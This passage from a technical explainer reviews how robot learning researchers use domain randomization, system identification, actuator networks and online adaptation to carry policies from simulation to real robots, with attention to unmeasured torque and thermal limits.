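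Training may also rarely sample a robot like the real one. If six of the real robot's parameters each lie in the worst tenth of their range, independent draws put all six there about once in a million episodes. *Physical AI* warns that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

Engineers can give the bad cases more weight. In the example, averaging only the worst two simulators gives 2.5, which exceeds the budget. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that similarly gives more weight to versions of the physics that lead to higher costs or lower rewards. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) goes further and trains the policy for the worst case within a set of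 possible physics. In simulated tests, its policies stayed safe in 87% of environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

Randomization works best when the simulator models the right physics but has the wrong value for a parameter, such as a mass or a delay. It may also discourage an exploit that works only at one value of friction. But if every sampled simulator contains the same error, a policy can exploit it in all of them. For example, varying the robot's mass would not have stopped the policies in Habitat from sliding along walls. Randomization also can't enforce a limit that the simulator doesn't model, such as motor temperature.

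Randomization can also miss an error that depends on speed if it applies the same range at every speed. At 300 rad/s, the 48 V motor described earlier delivers 9 N·m instead of the 20 N·m in its description file. Reducing the simulated motor's torque by up to 20% at all speeds still leaves it with at least 16 N·m at 300 rad/s, and makes it too weak at low speed.

### A quadruped that walked without randomization

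Some policies trained without randomization fail immediately on hardware. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without any randomization or noise stayed upright in simulation about as often as the randomized policy. On the real bicycle, policies trained this way vibrated strongly and fell at once. The comparison doesn't show which of the missing variations mattered.

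Other robots don't need it. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the Laikago, a Unitree quadruped, without randomizing its physics. The robot walked, trotted and paced on its first attempts. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move together, while in a pace, the two legs on the same side do. The team then made the conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay upright for ten seconds:

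| Most the policy could handle | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |

The simulation figures are averages over three policies, but the team tested only one policy per gait on the robot for fear of damaging it. The robot's own delay was usually below 4 ms, less than these policies could tolerate. To test whether randomization could increase that tolerance, Xie and colleagues trained another policy with a random delay of up to 20 ms and no other variation. It tolerated a delay of 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot.

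Two other designs failed on the robot even after the team randomized mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. In one, the policy received no estimate of the body's speed. The pacing robot often fell sideways because it couldn't control sideways drift it didn't measure. Adding sideways pushes to training didn't help.

The other design raised joint stiffness from 40 to 160 N·m per radian. The trotting robot moved stiffly and sometimes kicked a foot backward when the policy acted as if the foot were on the ground while it was still in the air. TOCABI's stiff position policies were similarly sensitive to footfall timing.

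Randomization even made some of these policies less robust. In simulation, the policy without a speed estimate tolerated 38 ms of delay with randomization, up from 12 ms and far more than the robot needed. But the extra mass it could carry fell from 18 to 9 kg, although mass was one of the randomized parameters, and the sideways push it could withstand fell from 22 to 13 N.

Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings, and they recommend randomizing only the parameters that tests show to matter. Their evidence comes from one robot and three moderate gaits, and they expect larger differences between simulation and reality for running and jumping. They note that other quadrupeds have needed a better motor model or training with random delays. The Booster K1 humanoid, which shook until its training included delay, may be another example.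 Staying upright for ten seconds is also weak evidence that a robot kept within its torque or temperature limits.

### How often a real arm reached its joint limits

In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) counted how often a real robot reached a limit. A KUKA arm used two of its joints to move its hand to a target and hold it there. The software ended an attempt if a joint came within 20 degrees of its mechanical stop.

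The team randomized delay, sensor noise and the response of the joints to commands. It trained policies with a top joint speed of either 1 or 0.35 rad/s, but always limited the real arm to 0.35 rad/s. The table shows the share of real attempts that ended at a joint limit:

| Training method | Trained at 1 rad/s | Trained at 0.35 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 46% | 10% |
| All three parameters randomized from the start | 8% | 16% |
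| No randomization at first, then one parameter at a time | 4% | 20% |
| No randomization at first, then one, two and finally all three parameters | 29% | Not tested |
| No randomization at first, then all three parameters at once | 52% | Not tested |

When training and deployment speeds differed, the effect of randomization depended on how the team introduced it. Randomizing all three parameters from the start, or adding them one at a time, prevented most of the stops. Introducing all three at once late in training led to slightly more stops than no randomization. Training at the robot's actual speed, without randomization, cut the stop rate from 46% to 10%. At that speed, the randomized policies reached their limits more often, but each was tested on only 50 targets, and the difference between 10% and 16% could be chance.

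The randomization ranges may have been too wide for the slower training. The team deliberately chose unrealistic ranges, including delays of up to one second. At 0.35 rad/s, the policy trained with everything randomized also earned less reward on the robot than the policy trained without randomization.

### SPiDR: treating disagreement as a cost

Disagreement among sampled simulators can also show where their predictions are unreliable. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement to make a policy more careful. At each training step, it computes the robot's next state in several simulators with different parameters. The more the predictions differ, the more the uncertain parameters matter at that moment, and the harder it is to predict the real robot's response.

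The method replaces the safety cost $c$ with $c + \lambda v$, where $v$ is the variance of the simulators' predictions, summed over the robot's state variables, and $\lambda$ is a weight the engineer chooses. Suppose half the simulators predict a knee speed of 2.0 rad/s and the other half 2.4 rad/s, and they agree on everything else. The variance is 0.04, so a $\lambda$ of 10 adds 0.4 to the cost. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree or to leave a margin for them.

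The method rests on a bound for the cost on the real robot:

$$J_C^{\text{real}} \le J_C^{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$J_C^{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost in the sampled simulators. $D$ measures how far the simulated next state is from the real one, averaged over the situations the policy encounters, and $L$ measures how strongly future costs depend on the state. The real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most an amount proportional to the simulators' average error.

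Small errors raise the bound a lot because they affect every later step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an $L$ of 1, an average error of 0.01 adds 0.99 to the bound, nearly all of a budget of 1. Engineers can't measure $D$ without data from the robot, so SPiDR instead uses how much the simulators' predictions differ.

The team tested the method on two real robots. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with a higher cost for harder collisions. A Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow speed commands, with a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. A joint could incur this cost while still well short of its mechanical stop. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

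On both robots, ordinary randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. The paper charts the measured costs but doesn't state the numbers. SPiDR's car also did better at the task because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. Repeating the Go1 comparison with a different training algorithm gave the same result.

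As and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. In simulation, they widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with ordinary randomization still broke the limit. For the real car, they trained a policy with a budget of zero. This reduced the cost, but not enough, partly because the algorithm never found a policy that met such a strict budget in training.

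On the Go1, RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU trained on a single simulator with its default settings, without domain randomization, so this doesn't show that its way of measuring risk is worse. Combining that risk measure with domain randomization might work better, according to As and colleagues.

### What SPiDR's guarantee leaves out

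SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the real error, so engineers have to choose a large enough $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value on the robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run can be safe without any robot data, but only if the initial guess is high enough. The later adjustments need trials on the robot.

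An effect that all the simulators leave out also can't make their predictions differ. If the predictions are identical, $v$ is zero, and even a very large $\lambda$ adds nothing. The team's theory assumes that reality is close to the mixture of sampled simulators, and it includes a separate term for the error that differences between their predictions don't capture.

Ordinary randomization can fail when all the simulators share an error, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose every simulator gives command A a 60% chance of leading to a state that earns reward but counts as a violation, and command B a 50% chance. The budget allows 60%, so the trained policy uses A for its higher reward. On the real robot, the chances are 70% for A and 60% for B, so the policy exceeds the budget. Reweighting the simulators would not prevent this, because they all have the same error.

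Disagreement between simulators can still be an indirect sign of some missing effects. In one simulated test, the team trained car-driving policies without tyre forces, then ran them in a more detailed simulator that included those forces. Only SPiDR stayed within the limit. A likely reason is that the simulators' predictions differ most for forceful motion. In a simulated cart-pole swing-up task, disagreement grew with the size of the command and was greatest near the unstable upright position. A policy that avoids such situations may also avoid the speeds at which tyres slip.

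Heat is a harder case because a robot can overheat while moving predictably. A quadruped standing in a deep crouch barely moves, so simulators without a thermal model would predict nearly the same next state while its knee motors overheated.

### Random torques for effects without a named parameter

Cha and colleagues try to account for physics missing from the simulator without specifying what is missing. They start from the fact that changing a simulator's parameters affects a robot's motion in the same way as adding a certain torque at each joint and a force on the body. For example, a heavier forearm moves like the original forearm with an extra torque opposing its acceleration. Domain randomization therefore in effect adds many different torques, but only those the simulator's formulas can produce, which may not include the torques from flexible gears or uneven friction.

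Their method generates the extra torques with a small neural network:

$$\tau_{\text{extra}} = \tau_{\max}\tanh\left(f_{\phi}(s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state and $f_{\phi}$ is an untrained network. The network gets new random weights $\phi$ in every episode, so the same movement meets different resistance from one episode to the next. The cap $\tau_{\max}$ is 50 N·m at each joint, and a similar formula gives a force of up to 80 N on the body. Half the simulated robots receive no extra torque, because otherwise the policy doesn't learn a proper gait.

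The team compared this method on TOCABI with ordinary randomization and with random torques that don't depend on the robot's state. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) then published a revised version of the paper under the same title, with a different walking policy and harder tests. These are the results on the real robot, with separately trained policies for each method:

| Test | Domain randomization | Random torques | Random networks |
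|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, laboratory floor | 2 of 3 policies walked | None of 3 | All 3 |
| 2026, laboratory floor | Walked | Walked | Walked |
| 2026, soft gym mat, with heavier feet and extra batteries | None of 3 | Some fell or veered off course | All 3 |

The 2026 policies had a memory that helped them infer the robot's condition, and they were trained with a reward that guided each foot along a planned path. These changes may explain why ordinary randomization now worked on the laboratory floor. The 6 cm thick mat gave way under the feet, an effect that none of the methods had simulated directly.

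Simulated tests also favoured the random networks. When the team added a spring to every joint and commanded 0.8 m/s, the robot averaged 0.36 m/s with the random networks and did not move forward with ordinary randomization. The random networks did better even when the team varied the simulator's parameters over the ranges that ordinary randomization had used in training, with 99.7% of runs succeeding compared with 94.1%. The networks therefore seem to cover much of what randomizing the named parameters covers, though all the methods also randomized delay.

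The team measured falls and speed errors but did not report how often the joints exceeded their torque limits or how hard the feet landed. A policy that learns to resist random torques of up to 50 N·m might use more torque itself.

### Ranges that are too wide

If the randomization ranges are too wide, the policy has to work on very different robots and may become too cautious for the real one. When Xie and colleagues added randomization to the Laikago's successful trotting design, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot.

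Randomization ranges can also be too narrow. Cha and colleagues trained TOCABI policies with three sets of ranges and tested them in MuJoCo with the robot's normal parameters. The narrowest set varied body masses by up to 20% and the other parameters by similarly modest amounts, and it gave an error in forward speed of 0.35 m/s. The error fell to 0.20 m/s with the set that varied masses by up to 40%, then rose to 0.27 m/s with the 60% set.

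*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of randomization range on simulated control tasks and found that the best width depended on both the task and the training algorithm. Narrow ranges often made policies better at handling changed physics, but widening them further could undo the gain. According to *Physical AI*, automatic domain randomization starts with narrow ranges and widens each one only when the policy performs well enough.

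Cautious behavior sometimes keeps a robot within its limits, as it did for SPiDR's slower car, but it can also put more strain on the motors, as the Go2's crouch did.

Engineers often discover that training lacked a variation when they run the policy on the robot. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to imitate human movement, reports that a Unitree G1's ankles were too stiff when the team first ran its final policy on the robot, so the team added random bumps to the simulated ground. Training still began on a flat surface so the policy could learn the style of the movement first. For Boston Dynamics' Atlas, the team varied joint friction because the ankle linkage tended to stick.

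*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. This fits the Crazyflie flights, which were most accurate with measured values that were not randomized. The textbook also recommends testing a policy with parameters and delays absent from training. The Laikago's tolerance for delay showed that the training range alone doesn't reveal what a policy can withstand.

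## Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

System identification reduces the uncertainty that a policy trained with randomization has to handle. If no standard parameter describes an effect, engineers can train a neural network on recordings of the robot and use the network's output to correct the simulator.

### Fitting a simulator to swinging legs

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe an identification method for legged robots called PACE. It has four steps:

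1. Engineers hang the robot in the air and move all its joints at once for 20 to 60 seconds. The target angles follow a chirp, a wave whose frequency keeps rising.
2. They record the target and measured angles, typically at least 400 times a second.
3. They replay the targets in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters. Every joint has four: its inertia, a friction that grows with speed, a friction that doesn't, and an offset in the angle reading. All the joints share one command delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters.
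4. A search algorithm finds the copies with the smallest error, draws new parameters close to theirs, and repeats the replay.

The error of a copy with parameters $p$ is the average squared difference between the real and simulated joint angles over the $k$ recorded moments:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2$$

A close fit may only reproduce the peculiarities of one recording, so engineers also need to test it on motion they did not use for the fit.

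The legs swing freely because contact would add forces that the robot can't measure. On the ground, the body's inertia would also make it hard to measure that of the legs and motors, which is 10 to 100 times smaller. Ideally the chirp reaches half the policy's update rate, or 25 Hz for a policy that runs 50 times a second, but ANYmal's structure allowed only 2 Hz. A leg swinging in the air also needs much less torque than one that carries the robot, so these recordings provide little information about how the motors behave near their limits.

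Bjelonic and colleagues then trained walking policies without randomizing the robot's dynamics, though they still varied the ground friction and pushed the simulated robot. The policies transferred to three main robots and ten others. ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than with earlier methods, but the team had also added an energy term to the reward. The headline results cover transfer and efficiency, not limit violations.

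### How two simulators can agree on motion but not on torque

Leaving aside constant friction, a joint under PD control moves according to

$$I\ddot{q} + d\,\dot{q} = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $I$ is its inertia and $d$ its friction constant. As Bjelonic and colleagues point out, multiplying $I$, $d$, $K_p$ and $K_d$ by the same number leaves the motion unchanged. But it multiplies the torque.

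Suppose a simulator models a joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² and a stiffness of 40 N·m per radian, starting at rest half a radian from its target. The simulated motor applies 20 N·m, and the joint accelerates at 400 rad/s². In a second simulator with all four constants doubled, the motor applies 40 N·m and the acceleration is the same. Both simulators fit the recorded angles equally well, but only the second predicts a violation of a 25 N·m limit.

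PACE avoids this by using the robot's known PD constants instead of fitting them. The simulated torques are then correct only if the motor delivers the torque those constants imply. If it delivers 10% less, the fit compensates by making the inertia 11% too high, and the simulated torques are too high by the same percentage. A motor that delivers more than expected is more dangerous, because the simulator then understates the torque.

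A known load also resolves the ambiguity, because a softer joint sags further under the same weight. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, fitted stiffness, damping and inertia together from recordings of a motor under known loads. In 25 fits with different starting values, each parameter varied by less than 1%. (The Go2's thermal model had a similar ambiguity, which measurements of electrical power resolved.)

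Recordings can also leave it unclear how friction depends on speed. At a joint speed of 2 rad/s, a constant friction of 0.4 N·m has the same effect as friction proportional to speed at 0.2 N·m per rad/s. If the recordings contain only speeds close to 2 rad/s, both models fit. At 20 rad/s, the constant friction would still be 0.4 N·m, but the proportional friction would be 4 N·m. A chirp helps because it covers a range of speeds.

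### Choosing motions that reveal the parameters

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SPI-Active, a method that calculates which movements the robot should make. It first records ordinary walking and other prepared motions, then fits the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's body, together with a simple motor model. It compares short clips of motion because a long simulated replay of walking soon diverges from the recording.

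With this first estimate, the method looks for movements that would improve it most. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the predicted motion depends on each parameter. If a movement would look almost the same with a heavier body, it reveals little about the body's mass. The inverse of $F$ sets a lower bound on the uncertainty of any unbiased estimate, so SPI-Active searches for the commands $c$ that minimise

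$$\operatorname{tr}\left(F(c)^{-1}\right)$$

A policy trained directly to explore could behave erratically and endanger the robot, so Sobanbabu and colleagues optimise only the commands, such as speed, that they give to an existing walking policy. The robot carries out these commands, and the program fits the simulator's parameters again.

The method was tested on a Unitree G1 and on a Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its weight. Policies trained in the fitted simulator outperformed the alternatives by 42 to 63% on tasks such as precise jumps and weaving between poles. These figures measure how accurately the robots moved, not whether the motors stayed within their limits.

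### Networks that imitate a motor

In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's formula for a joint's torque with a neural network, called an actuator network. They used torque measurements from the joints of the four-legged robot ANYmal to train the network to predict torque from a joint's recent position errors and speeds (summarised in Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*). Because it uses recent history, such a network can reproduce delay and other effects that a formula based only on the current reading would miss.

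Few commercial robots have torque sensors, so Fey and colleagues developed an unsupervised version that needs only joint angles and speeds. They used it for a Unitree Z1 Pro arm mounted on a large quadruped. The arm's compact gears have complicated friction and lag, so motor current is a poor measure of torque.

The team recorded the arm's response to square waves, sine waves and random torques. Every 5 ms, the network reads the last 100 ms of a joint's position and speed errors and outputs a corrective torque. Because the recordings don't contain the right correction, the team trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping the simulated joint close to the recorded one.

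On a held-out throwing motion, the corrected simulator matched the arm's angles better than the alternatives did. The team also trained a throwing policy with each motor model. The policy from the corrected simulator threw farthest on the real arm and had the smallest gap between simulated and real distance. Policies trained in the uncorrected simulator or with randomization alone were unstable on the arm.

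Fey and colleagues measured angles and throwing distance but not limit violations. During development, however, fast movements clearly overloaded the arm, breaking two links and slightly deforming a third, and the team had to reinforce it. A better motor model can't prevent such damage if the simulator has no limit on the load in the links.

Reinforcement learning finds the corrective torques by trial and error. If the simulator is differentiable, a program can instead calculate how a small change to the motor model would alter the simulated motion, and adjust the model directly. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) does this for PAMY2, an arm that moves by inflating artificial muscles, with networks trained on 1.4 hours of recorded motion.

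On 800 further motions, the new networks gave an angle error 32% lower after one second than the same kind of network trained on torques calculated from the motion, and 6% lower after a single 2 ms step. Policies trained with the new networks could reach targets, catch a ball in a cup and play table tennis on the real arm. But they clearly outperformed policies trained with the torque-based networks only at table tennis, so a more accurate simulator did not always produce a better policy.

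Kovalev and colleagues compared several models of one small, highly geared motor. Each model had to reproduce ten seconds of held-out motion:

| Motor model | Average angle error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on torques from a test stand | 14.20 mrad |
| Three fitted parameters | 8.73 mrad |
| Network fitted to recorded motion | 7.54 mrad |
| Network that corrects the commands | 7.17 mrad |
| Torque chosen freely at every step to fit the test motion | 2.86 mrad |

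The test stand measured mostly steady motion, which may explain why its model did worst. The differences between the next three are small compared with the variation between measurements. The last row shows the closest match the simulator could achieve with any torque, not a usable motor model.

In a separate test, the team fitted inertia and friction for a small humanoid called miniPi, then trained a walking policy with the fitted values and no randomization. In seven seconds, the robot walked 1.64 m and turned 27 degrees off course, compared with 1.12 m and 109 degrees under a policy trained with default values. The team again measured motion, not torque or temperature.

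Small angle errors can hide large errors in torque. Schneider and colleagues derive the angle error that a torque error causes within one simulation step:

$$q_{t+1} - \hat{q}_{t+1} = \Delta t^2\, M^{-1}\,(\tau_t - \hat{\tau}_t)$$

Here $M$ is the robot's inertia, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and hats mark simulated values. If the simulator misses a 10 N·m spike lasting 2 ms on a single joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m², the simulated angle is off by only 0.8 mrad. The difference stays that small if an equal and opposite error follows. A spike that could damage a gear would therefore barely affect the fit.

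### Comparing walks that never line up

Matching a recording moment by moment works for a suspended leg or a fixed arm. A walking robot is harder, because small differences at each footfall add up until the real and simulated robots are doing different things. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the timing and compare how often each joint angle, joint speed and policy command occurs. They sort the $n$ simulated values $x$ and the $n$ real values $y$ by size, then average the differences:

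$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

If a joint passes through 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 rad in simulation and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 rad on the robot, sorting each set and pairing the values in order gives a difference of 0.1 rad for every pair, so the distance between the two sets is 0.1 rad. Measuring this distance doesn't require a motion-capture system.

Dao and Fern first tried to recover known friction and inertia values from simulated Go2 data that contained noise and timing errors. At the highest noise level, their estimates were off by 19% on average, compared with 86% when they matched the same readings moment by moment. Their friction estimate for the lowest leg joint was still off by 47%.

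They then tied a spring to one hind leg of a real Go2 and recorded 64 walks of four seconds each. A search algorithm adjusted a small network that added torque at the affected joint until the simulated walks resembled the real ones, and the team trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. They repeated the process, without the spring, for a Go2 walking on its hind legs. The table gives the larger of the forward and sideways position errors after four seconds, for a selection of commands:

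| Command | Original policy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, forwards at 1 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.25 m |
| Spring, backwards at 1 m/s | 2.2 m | About 0.4 m |
| Spring, sideways at 1 m/s, first direction | Failed | 0.21 m |
| Spring, sideways at 1 m/s, other direction | 0.90 m | 0.49 m |
| Hind legs, sideways at 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Hind legs, turning on the spot | 0.03 m | 0.25 m |

The last row shows that a correction can make one movement worse even when it improves most others. Dao and Fern measured drift by hand, to within about 5 cm, and did not count limit violations.

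The type of correction also has to suit the error. In simulation, adjusting friction and inertia could not reproduce the spring's effect and made the policy much worse. When friction and inertia were the only errors, fitting them worked almost perfectly, and the networks did not help.

### ASAP and its two broken humanoids

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the policy's commands instead of the motor torques. The researchers first trained policies in simulation to copy movements from videos of people, including athletes' jumps and goal celebrations. They then ran the policies on a real Unitree G1 while recording the robot with motion capture.

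If the simulator replays the recorded commands $a_t$, the simulated robot moves differently from the real one. The team therefore trained a second network to add a correction $\Delta a_t$ to each command, so that

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,\ a_t + \Delta a_t)$$

comes close to the robot's recorded next state. Here $s_t$ is the robot's state and $f_{\text{sim}}$ the simulator. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands, and the simulated robot then fails to jump just as the real one does. The team froze this network, trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator, and ran the new policy on the robot without the correction.

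ASAP first tested its method between two simulators, with one standing in for the real robot. After replaying one second of motion, the average position error of the body parts was 81 mm without a correction, 78 mm with fitted parameters and 38 mm with ASAP. ASAP had no advantage after only a quarter of a second, so its benefit came from slowing the build-up of errors.

The team could not collect enough data on the real G1 to use the full method, which corrects all 23 joints. That would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but the energetic movements quickly overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team instead used 100 clips to correct only the four ankle joints, where the G1's linkage makes the simulator particularly inaccurate.

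They compared the policies before and after correction on two movements:

| Movement on the real G1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kick, included in the recordings | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm |
| Basketball celebration, not included | 159 mm | 112 mm |

The errors fell by 18% and 30%. The improvement on the second movement suggests that the correction captured something general about the ankles. But two movements are a small sample, and the hardware test did not include the competing methods.

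The training reward penalised exceeding the limits on joint angle, speed and torque, but Gao and colleagues do not report how often the real robot exceeded them. Their correction could hide a torque violation. Suppose the real motor applies 20 N·m, of which 3 N·m goes to overcoming friction that the simulator lacks. To reproduce the motion, the network weakens the command until the simulated motor applies 17 N·m. The corrected simulator would then show torque within an 18 N·m limit that the real motor exceeds.

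### Why the most useful data are dangerous to collect

Engineers need recordings from near a limit to model how the robot behaves there, but making those recordings can push the robot past that limit, as the damage to the G1 robots suggests.

SPI-Active's motor model shows why gentle recordings aren't enough. It reduces the torque $\tau_{\text{PD}}$ that the PD controller requests according to

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa\tanh\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{PD}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

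where $\kappa$ is the most the motor can produce. For a request of 5 N·m, a motor with a $\kappa$ of 20 N·m delivers 4.90 N·m, and one with a $\kappa$ of 40 N·m delivers 4.97 N·m. Sensor noise could easily hide the difference. For a request of 20 N·m, the two deliver 15.2 and 18.5 N·m. Only the harder test shows which motor the robot has.

Falls are worse because they may leave no usable data. Dao and Fern also tried their method on Digit, a humanoid that fell every time it was told to walk backwards. They had no recordings of backward walking, so the corrected simulator didn't reproduce the fall. Adding the falls to the data would not have solved the problem. A robot can fall in many ways, and the search could match the recordings with any change that makes the simulated robot fall, even one unlike the real cause.

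Some teams protect the robot while recording and accept that the data will lack motions at its limits. Schneider and colleagues limited the air pressure so that PAMY2 could not reach its joint limits, and their software slowed any joint that moved too fast. The recorded motions were also fairly smooth. When the team weakened the penalty on abrupt commands, the resulting policies were jerkier and did worse on the real arm, probably because the recordings did not include such motions.

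Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, had even narrower data. Their robot, Saturn Lite, is a 32 kg hexapod with waterproof motors. Under its first policy, trained with ordinary randomization, the real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards. The team then trained an actuator network on their only usable recordings, which were of backward walking on flat ground. Under a new policy trained with this network, the robot walked forwards on flat ground, though unsteadily, and could not climb stairs. Hu and colleagues suspect that the narrow data caused these remaining problems, but they did not test this by adding other movements to the data.

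The team then measured the motors by driving them with sine waves. Static friction in a lower-leg motor was 0.44 N·m, about nine times as much as in a Unitree Go1, and removing the waterproof seals reduced it by 70%. When they added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot stood still during training because the policy's early, random commands were too weak to overcome the friction. Training succeeded when they randomized the friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, and the real robot then walked steadily and climbed stairs. They judged the policies by whether the robot walked or fell, and did not measure torque or contact force.

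Relying on a second simulator, Webots, would have misled the team. The policy trained without static friction did best there, and the one trained with the actuator network failed, but the order was reversed on the real robot on flat ground.

If the machine can't fall and its parts are light, engineers can record motion beyond the range the policy will use. *KlaskTron*, by Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that plays a tabletop game by sliding a magnet under the board. The team recorded 12.5 minutes of motion with commands of up to 0.7 m/s in each direction, then limited the policy to 0.4 m/s. The recordings included commands the motors could not follow, so a network trained on them learned the motors' limits. Policies trained with this network and no randomization worked on the real machine, while those trained with an ideal PD controller and randomization failed.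 The network's speed error was typically 0.013 m/s but reached 0.049 m/s in the sample motions, and the team did not report limit violations.

Recordings also go out of date. PAMY2's tendons stretch and its 3D-printed parts wear and deform, so Schneider and colleagues have to record new data and retrain their networks regularly.

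## Adapting and intervening while the robot runs

A simulator fitted to earlier recordings can't account for later changes in payload, wind or wear, so some controllers adjust while the robot is working. Some policies keep their weights fixed and infer hidden conditions, such as a payload, from recent motion. Other systems keep training the policy, or re-estimate part of a model, on the robot itself. A run-time override doesn't change the policy but replaces its commands when the robot gets close to a limit.

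### Inferring a payload from half a second of walking

Many later methods for inferring hidden conditions build on Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in *RMA* (2021). It trains a teacher and a student, both in simulation:

1. The teacher receives 17 numbers that only the simulator can supply: the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. It compresses them into eight numbers, $z$, and learns to walk with $z$ as an extra input.
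2. The student receives only the last 0.5 seconds of joint readings, body tilt, foot contacts and commands. From these it learns to produce an estimate $\hat{z}$ of the teacher's eight numbers by minimising $\|\hat{z} - z\|^2$.

While the student learns, the simulated robot walks using the student's estimates, including the poor early ones, so the training data include stumbles. On the real robot, the policy uses the student's estimate in place of $z$. This estimate updates 10 times a second, while the policy sets new joint targets 100 times a second.

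RMA works because the same command moves a leg differently under a load or on ice. In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, it succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 62.4% for ordinary domain randomization and 76.2% for a policy that received the true conditions. RMA used about 5% less torque than the randomized policy, but the robot's feet hit the ground slightly harder.

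A real Unitree A1 carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. In one of these runs, the estimate changed when the feet began to slip and the robot regained its rhythm, but its knee torque settled slightly higher. Adaptation can therefore preserve balance by using up some of the torque margin. The payload trials covered only 3 m, or about nine seconds at the speed rewarded in training, so they don't show whether the motors would have overheated.

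As with a fitted simulator, different conditions can produce the same motion. A leg that moves less than commanded may be carrying more weight or have a weaker motor. Kumar and colleagues argue that the student doesn't need to identify the true cause if its estimate leads to the right action. But the cause matters for a torque limit. When the policy requests 10% more torque to lift a heavier payload, the motor produces 10% more, whereas the same request to a weakened motor may only restore the original torque.

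*DiAReL* (Malmir, Josifovski and colleagues, 2023) estimates disturbances instead of hidden properties. A network calculates which command would have produced the observed motion in an undisturbed simulator. The difference between that command and the actual one is the estimated disturbance. The policy, which controls a KUKA arm, receives a window of these estimates covering up to 0.3 seconds. It held the arm more steadily at its target than policies that didn't receive the estimates.

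### When the robot falls before the estimate changes

An estimate helps only if it arrives before the failure. If it needs a full half second of readings and a fall takes 0.3 seconds, it comes too late. A body 30 cm above the floor that loses all support lands even sooner:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3}{9.81}} \approx 0.25\ \text{s}$$

RMA's estimate may start to change before the new motion fills the whole window, but up to 0.1 seconds can pass between updates. Until the next update, the policy still reacts to joint angles and tilt, but it uses the old estimate. This often works, but Kumar and colleagues report that the robot sometimes failed after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs.

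Other limits allow more or less time to respond. A torque spike from an early footfall can be over within tens of milliseconds. Overheating usually takes minutes, but a motor's temperature may not be detectable from half a second of motion.

A policy can adapt sooner if it updates its estimate at every sensor reading. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 teacher policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, then trained one small student policy to imitate them all. The student's memory holds 16 numbers, from which a linear formula can recover the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately. *RAPTOR* reports that the student adapts within milliseconds.

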